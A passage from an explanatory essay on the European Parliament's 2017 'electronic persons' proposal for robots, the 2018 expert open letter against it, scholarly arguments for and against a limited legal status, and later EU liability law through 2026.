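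But the translation explains only a small part of the dispute. The English text also contains the words "electronic persons" and "electronic personality", so an English reader would not think it meant a special category of property. The request to examine all the options is the same in both languages. In the French statement on Nevejans's slide, Delvaux herself used the term *personnalité juridique* when she denied that her report required the status, so the two women were arguing about the same concept in the same language. The Independent's journalists, working in English, had also read the text as a proposal to grant the status.

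The French wording may have mattered more to people who read paragraph 59(f) only as an isolated quotation. Without its opening words, the French paragraph begins with the creation of a legal personality, qualified only by *à terme* (in the long run).

### Whether robots would have had rights

Delvaux denied that the Parliament wanted to give robots *human* rights, and neither her draft nor the resolution proposes them.

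The denial does not cover other kinds of rights. The committee had deleted "specific rights" from the draft but had not ruled any out. Two years after the vote, Maastricht University still described the proposal as creating "specific legal rights and responsibilities" while ruling out human rights. That misstates the adopted wording, but any working version of the status would probably have required something close to it.

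### What the critics had read

Delvaux's complaint that the experts had read only part of her report is the weakest point in her press release, at least as it applies to Nevejans. Nevejans's 2016 study for the committee, a copy of which is on the Italian health news site Quotidiano Sanità, describes the draft motion, its annex and its explanatory statement. She had also gone through the adopted resolution for the Caen conference, and her slides include passages from recitals T, AB, AC and AI and from paragraphs 56 and 59.

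On the slide about paragraph 56, however, Nevejans quotes only part of the text. She includes the rule that a trainer's responsibility grows with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, but she replaces the members' statement that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot with an ellipsis. The slide was about proportional liability, so she may have cut the statement for length. But it is the best sentence in the resolution for Delvaux's side, and the signatories did not mention it in their letter either. Delvaux's complaint would have been stronger if she had accused her critics of quoting selectively.

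It is less clear what the other signatories had read. Some presumably knew only the letter and the paragraph it attacked. At least one had read more widely. This signatory, writing for the RENFORCE Blog in June 2018, cited paragraph 56 and described 59(f) as a request for analysis, but still opposed electronic personhood.

Nevejans does not seem to have published a direct reply to the press release. She had already answered its central point in her 2017 slides, but not the charge of partial reading.

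### Whether manufacturers wanted the status

Sharkey accused manufacturers of being behind the idea, but the best-documented industry reaction suggests otherwise. In June 2016 the VDMA, a German engineering association whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, objected to Delvaux's draft as too complicated and too early. Patrick Schwarzkopf, its managing director for robotics and automation, told reporters at a trade fair in Munich that electronic persons "could happen in 50 years but not in 10 years". He expected such a framework to be "very bureaucratic" and to stunt the development of robotics, according to a Reuters story that Fortune ran as *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as 'Electronic Persons' in Europe* (2016). He accepted, however, that self-driving cars would soon need a legal framework.

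One association does not speak for every company, and Schwarzkopf was reacting to a draft that included a register, compulsory insurance and a duty to report how many robots a firm used. Some manufacturers might have liked electronic personhood without those requirements. But for a company that wanted to limit its liability, the more obvious choice was to lobby for option (c), which offered limited liability and, under the adopted wording, did not require the robot to be a person.

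Nevejans's version of the charge was more cautious and did not depend on what manufacturers wanted. On one of her 2017 slides, she had only asked whether the purpose of legal personality was to relieve the manufacturer or designer of responsibility. She spoke to Delcker about its effect rather than its purpose. The robot ethicist Kate Darling similarly told Gizmodo Australia that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". A rule can weaken a company's reasons to build safe robots even if the company never asked for it. Whether electronic personhood would have done so depends partly on whether victims could still sue the manufacturer when the robot's fund ran out, which the resolution leaves to the Commission.

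## Defences of a limited legal status, and what EU law did, 2018 to 2026

Alain Bensoussan, a Paris lawyer who had argued for a "robot personality" since 2013, denied that the status would free manufacturers from liability. He answered the open letter in July 2018 in *Réflexions sur la personne robot*, published in Planète Robots. He wrote that nobody wanted to make machines equal to humans, and repeated Delvaux's explanation that the purpose was to compensate victims.

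He did not explain what would keep manufacturers liable. He mainly argued that robots have intelligence and "decisional freedom" (*liberté décisionnelle*), so the law should put them in a category that matches their capacities. His evidence included machines that paint a Rembrandt, beat a Go champion and choose investments. He also wrote that IBM's Watson detected 90% of tongue cancers, where oncologists found 50%. The signatories had complained about this kind of press claim. Even if the claims were all accurate, it is not obvious why a machine that outperforms a doctor would need to be capable of owing money.

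Corval (2023), in *Les revendications de droits pour les robots*, gives a fuller version of Bensoussan's case. The argument is that if nobody can fully predict a robot's behaviour, the robot has a margin of indeterminacy comparable to human freedom, and tracing responsibility becomes too hard. A register would give each robot an identity, and capital attached to it would pay victims. The scheme includes a charter of robot rights, though Corval finds its protection of the machine fairly vague and symbolic. Nevejans's fear of unwanted rights therefore applies more to Bensoussan's proposal than to the resolution.

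Corval also quotes Bruno Maisonnier, who founded the robot maker Aldebaran Robotics, asking who would be morally responsible for what a learning robot does and answering "probably nobody". Delcker (2018) reported in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* that some manufacturers and their affiliates supported the status, but named none. Sharkey's accusation therefore has slightly more support than the German engineering association's opposition suggests, although neither source shows that these manufacturers wanted to avoid paying.

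### Bertolini's functional case

Delvaux had also credited the idea to Andrea Bertolini, who teaches private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. Her assistant and a former member of the Parliament likewise credited Bertolini and Bensoussan, according to Cato Unbound's *A Gradual Way Forward* (2018). Bertolini spoke about liability and insurance at a workshop Delvaux hosted on 9 April 2018 (Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, 2018).

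But Bertolini rejects Delvaux's reason for the status, that a very autonomous robot may leave nobody liable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, his 2020 study for the European Parliament, he calls this "responsibility gap" at most a misperception. Somebody designed the robot to learn without supervision, somebody chose to use it in a public street, and somebody may have taught it a dangerous habit. The law can make any of them pay. This is close to Nevejans's scheme for allocating liability. Bertolini also agrees with her that nothing in the nature of today's machines justifies treating them as persons, and he would ban a machine that could choose its own ends.

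He defends the status only as a practical tool. Companies have legal personality because it simplifies their dealings, separates their assets from their owners' and limits liability, and he thinks some classes of machine might need the same things. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sketch how this might work. The law would require registration, public disclosure, minimum capital and possibly insurance. The people and firms that built and ran the machine could hold shares in it, collect its earnings and bear its losses in proportion.

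The main benefit for victims would be a single defendant. After a crash involving a self-driving car, an injured pedestrian may have to choose whether to sue the car's producer, the company that runs the driving service, the owner or the person behind the wheel. If the car were an electronic person, the pedestrian could sue it and leave the others to divide the cost.

That answers half of Nevejans's dilemma well. She had argued that the status would be pointless if human beings acted for the robot, but here they act for it throughout and the pedestrian still gains something. The law already allows things with no will to be represented. Rouvière (2018), in *Le robot-personne ou Frankenstein revisité*, mentions a Hindu idol that had the legal personality to sue for the return of property, and an appeal that a London court accepted in the name of the god Shiva.

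Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that the present system of holding makers or owners liable would stop working once machines were fully autonomous, and that robots should then have a legal personality "like companies have". This would not mean that a robot was conscious or could marry. Her reply addresses the fear of human rights for robots but not the dilemma, because she did not say who would act for a robot as directors act for a company.

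Jacob Turner, a British lawyer, gives a more useful reply in *Robot Rules* (2019), which cites the letter. He describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, and as a fiction that serves a society's aims. The signatories had rejected the natural person, the company and the trust as models, but on Turner's account lawmakers need not copy any of them. They could let an AI system own assets and owe debts, and require its registration, without adding other rights or obligations. This shows that a limited status is possible, but not that it is needed. Turner's practical argument for it is that responsibility for AI is hard to assign, but Bertolini and Nevejans both think the law can assign it without creating a new legal person.

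Turner also cites Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, who argues that a limited liability company with no members could own an autonomous system under the law of some American states. If Bayern is right, a robot could have something close to legal personality without a human owner. Victims have most reason to fear this version, which is the half of the dilemma that Nevejans thought impossible.

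### The scholarly critics

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had opposed electronic persons before the letter, in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accepted that lawmakers could create such persons but thought it "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome", a phrase quoted in Bertolini and Episcopo's *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022). They worried mainly that an electronic person would violate somebody's rights and nobody could hold it to account.

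This is a better objection than Nevejans's dilemma because it does not depend on whether a robot can act in law without consciousness. It also has a precedent, which Turner cites alongside their paper. Several governments had set up the International Tin Council as a separate legal person, and when it ran out of money in 1985, the English courts refused to make those governments pay its debts.

Bertolini and Episcopo reply that Bryson and colleagues may be right about some machines but cannot rule out the status for all of them. They concede, however, that in liability cases the status would mainly serve to cap what victims can claim. Unless the robot earned money, some person or company would have to provide its capital, and if it charged a fee, its users would be paying. Insurance or an ordinary cap on damages could achieve the same result. One of their examples is trading software, where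 registration would show what the program may do and whom it represents, whereas the argument in 2018 centred on an injured pedestrian.

Rouvière, a law professor at Aix-Marseille, doubts that the status could remain just a legal technique. Nobody mistakes a company for a human being, but robots imitate human actions, so people might come to believe that a robot with legal personality really is a person. He thinks this would invite further analogies, such as a right to maintenance or to a reasonable lifespan. Bensoussan's charter gives this worry some support because it already combines a compensation scheme with protection for the robot.

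### Would manufacturers escape liability?

To test the charge, suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist and damages a shopfront. The injury costs €60,000 and the property damage €30,000. The robot's fund holds €10,000, and the maker can pay whatever it owes.

| Rule | Paid for injury and property damage |
|---|---|
| The maker is fully liable | €90,000 |
| The maker is liable for the injury, but property claims stop at the fund | €70,000 |
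| The robot alone is liable and has only its fund | €10,000 |
| Compulsory insurance covers up to €100,000 | €90,000 |

Under the property cap, the shopkeeper loses €20,000. But that cap comes from the fund options in Delvaux's draft, not from the paragraph on electronic persons. Lawmakers could impose it without giving a robot any legal status.

Nevejans's charge is correct if the robot replaces the maker as the debtor. A maker that had put €10,000 into the fund would avoid paying the other €80,000, and the victims would bear that loss. If the robot were an additional debtor, the fund would pay the first €10,000 and the maker would pay the other €80,000. Bensoussan's denial is correct only in that second case. The Parliament did not specify in paragraph 59(f) which arrangement it meant.

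Paragraph 52, on not restricting compensation because a machine caused the harm, protects the size of the claim but does not clearly solve this problem. If the robot alone is liable, the victims still have a claim worth €90,000 but can collect only €10,000. A lawyer could argue that naming a debtor with so little money is itself a restriction, but the paragraph does not require the debtor to be able to pay.

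An insurer pays the same €90,000 whether the policy covers the robot's liability or its owner's. This supports Nevejans's 2016 claim that insurance would do more for victims than personhood, but it does not fully answer the worry about incentives. If owners buy the insurance, a maker suffers from a dangerous design only when insurers charge more for that model and customers notice.

### What the EU decided

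The Commission published its communication on AI on 25 April 2018, about three weeks after the letter. Nevejans had feared it would include legal personality for robots, but it did not. Maastricht University called the Commission's strategy a possible "blocking wall" against further discussion of the idea, "at least for now".

The only evidence that the letter influenced the strategy is its timing. Maastricht University describes the letter and the strategy in succession without saying that one caused the other. The Commission had shown little interest in electronic persons before the letter.

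In May 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group on liability, which reported in November 2019. The experts saw "currently no need" for a new legal personality, as quoted in Bertolini's study for the European Parliament. They thought the law could generally trace harm caused by even fully autonomous technology to human beings or existing legal persons, and that where it could not, new duties for them would work better than a new kind of person. They also thought that an electronic person with its own fund would in effect cap liability, and that victims would try to get around the cap by "piercing the electronic veil".

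Bertolini thinks the experts reached much the same position as the signatories through better reasoning, but he objects that they generalised about technologies that have little in common.

Under the group's alternative, as Bertolini and Episcopo report, the operator would be strictly liable for technology that could typically cause significant harm in public places, including delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. The producer would also be liable for a defect that arose after the sale if it still controlled the product. If the operator had failed to log data, doubts would be resolved in the victim's favour. An injured cyclist would then not need to prove that anybody had foreseen the delivery robot's new route, which was the difficulty Delvaux had started from in 2016.

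The European Parliament took a similar view in October 2020, after Delvaux had left it. Members voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a regulation on liability for AI, according to the parliamentary tracking site Parltrack. In paragraph 7 of the resolution, they wrote that harm involving AI nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with the system, and that it is therefore "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Delvaux had told Delcker in 2018 that the Parliament might eventually decide "that it is not a good idea".

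*AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary on that resolution, treats it as a decision that personhood for AI is undesirable. The resolution describes personhood only as unnecessary, and something unnecessary today may become useful later. Bertolini and Episcopo find even this wording too sweeping. They point out that lawyers could describe everything a company does as a set of contracts between people, yet nobody concludes from this that companies are useless.

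The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. That July, in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. This would give victims the one defendant that he and Episcopo had wanted from electronic personhood, without creating a new legal person.

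Members of the European Parliament are still arguing about whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who supports bringing them back: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU did pass Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the maker is liable for defects even when it is not at fault. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the maker can also be liable for faulty updates, and for missing security updates while it still controls the software. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that consumers can also claim for lost data.

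Two other provisions matter more to this dispute. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim. The maker of the delivery robot can therefore no longer defeat a claim by showing that the robot was sound when it left the factory. The maker can still contest the presumption, but the cyclist has a much better case than in 2016.

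Member states have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

The directive also leaves out some of the harm that worried members in 2017, when they wrote about machines that negotiate and conclude contracts. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses the customer's money. JPMorgan, for example, makes the customer bear its AI agent's losses. An electronic person with its own capital could in theory cover such losses, but a rule requiring the bank to pay could also cover them.

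### The dispute since 2023

Nevejans still objects to language that makes machines sound like people. In June 2023 she and five others, including Raja Chatila, who had also signed the open letter, published *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !* in Le Point. They proposed that lawmakers replace the term "artificial intelligence" with more exact ones such as "algorithmic decision-support system". In their hypothetical example, two graduates with the same degree, Khadija and Nicolas, apply for the same job, and recruitment software helps to select only Nicolas. They argued that plainer words would make it obvious that human beings had designed the software and were responsible for it.

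The article does not mention electronic persons, but its argument extends Nevejans's 2016 objection from the word "person" to the word "intelligence". The objection is more persuasive here because the new term would change how people see the software without removing anyone's claim to compensation.

Bryson has not changed her mind either. In May 2026 she published *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (Bryson, 2026), a reply to someone who had written to her about a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. She argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, and that anything easy to manufacture and copy would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. This resembles the charge about manufacturers, but it concerns political power as well as unpaid damages.

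Pizzetti (2025) observes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products. National law might still offer a route to legal personhood. Turner cites an argument by Thomas Burri, a law professor based in Switzerland, that if one member state recognised an AI system as a legal person, the EU's free-movement rules could extend that status to the others.

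The letter's view of what machines can do has held up less well than its view of who should pay for the harm they cause. In 2018 the signatories accused lawmakers of overvaluing even the best robots, and Delcker described the state of the art as image recognition and playing Go. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that by October 2026 incidents involving AI agents had intensified the debate over who is responsible when they cause harm. But that debate is about how to divide responsibility among the companies that develop and supply the systems, and Nevejans wanted responsibility to rest with them. Some of the incidents raise the question of harm during testing, before a product is on the market, which the new Product Liability Directive was not written to cover.
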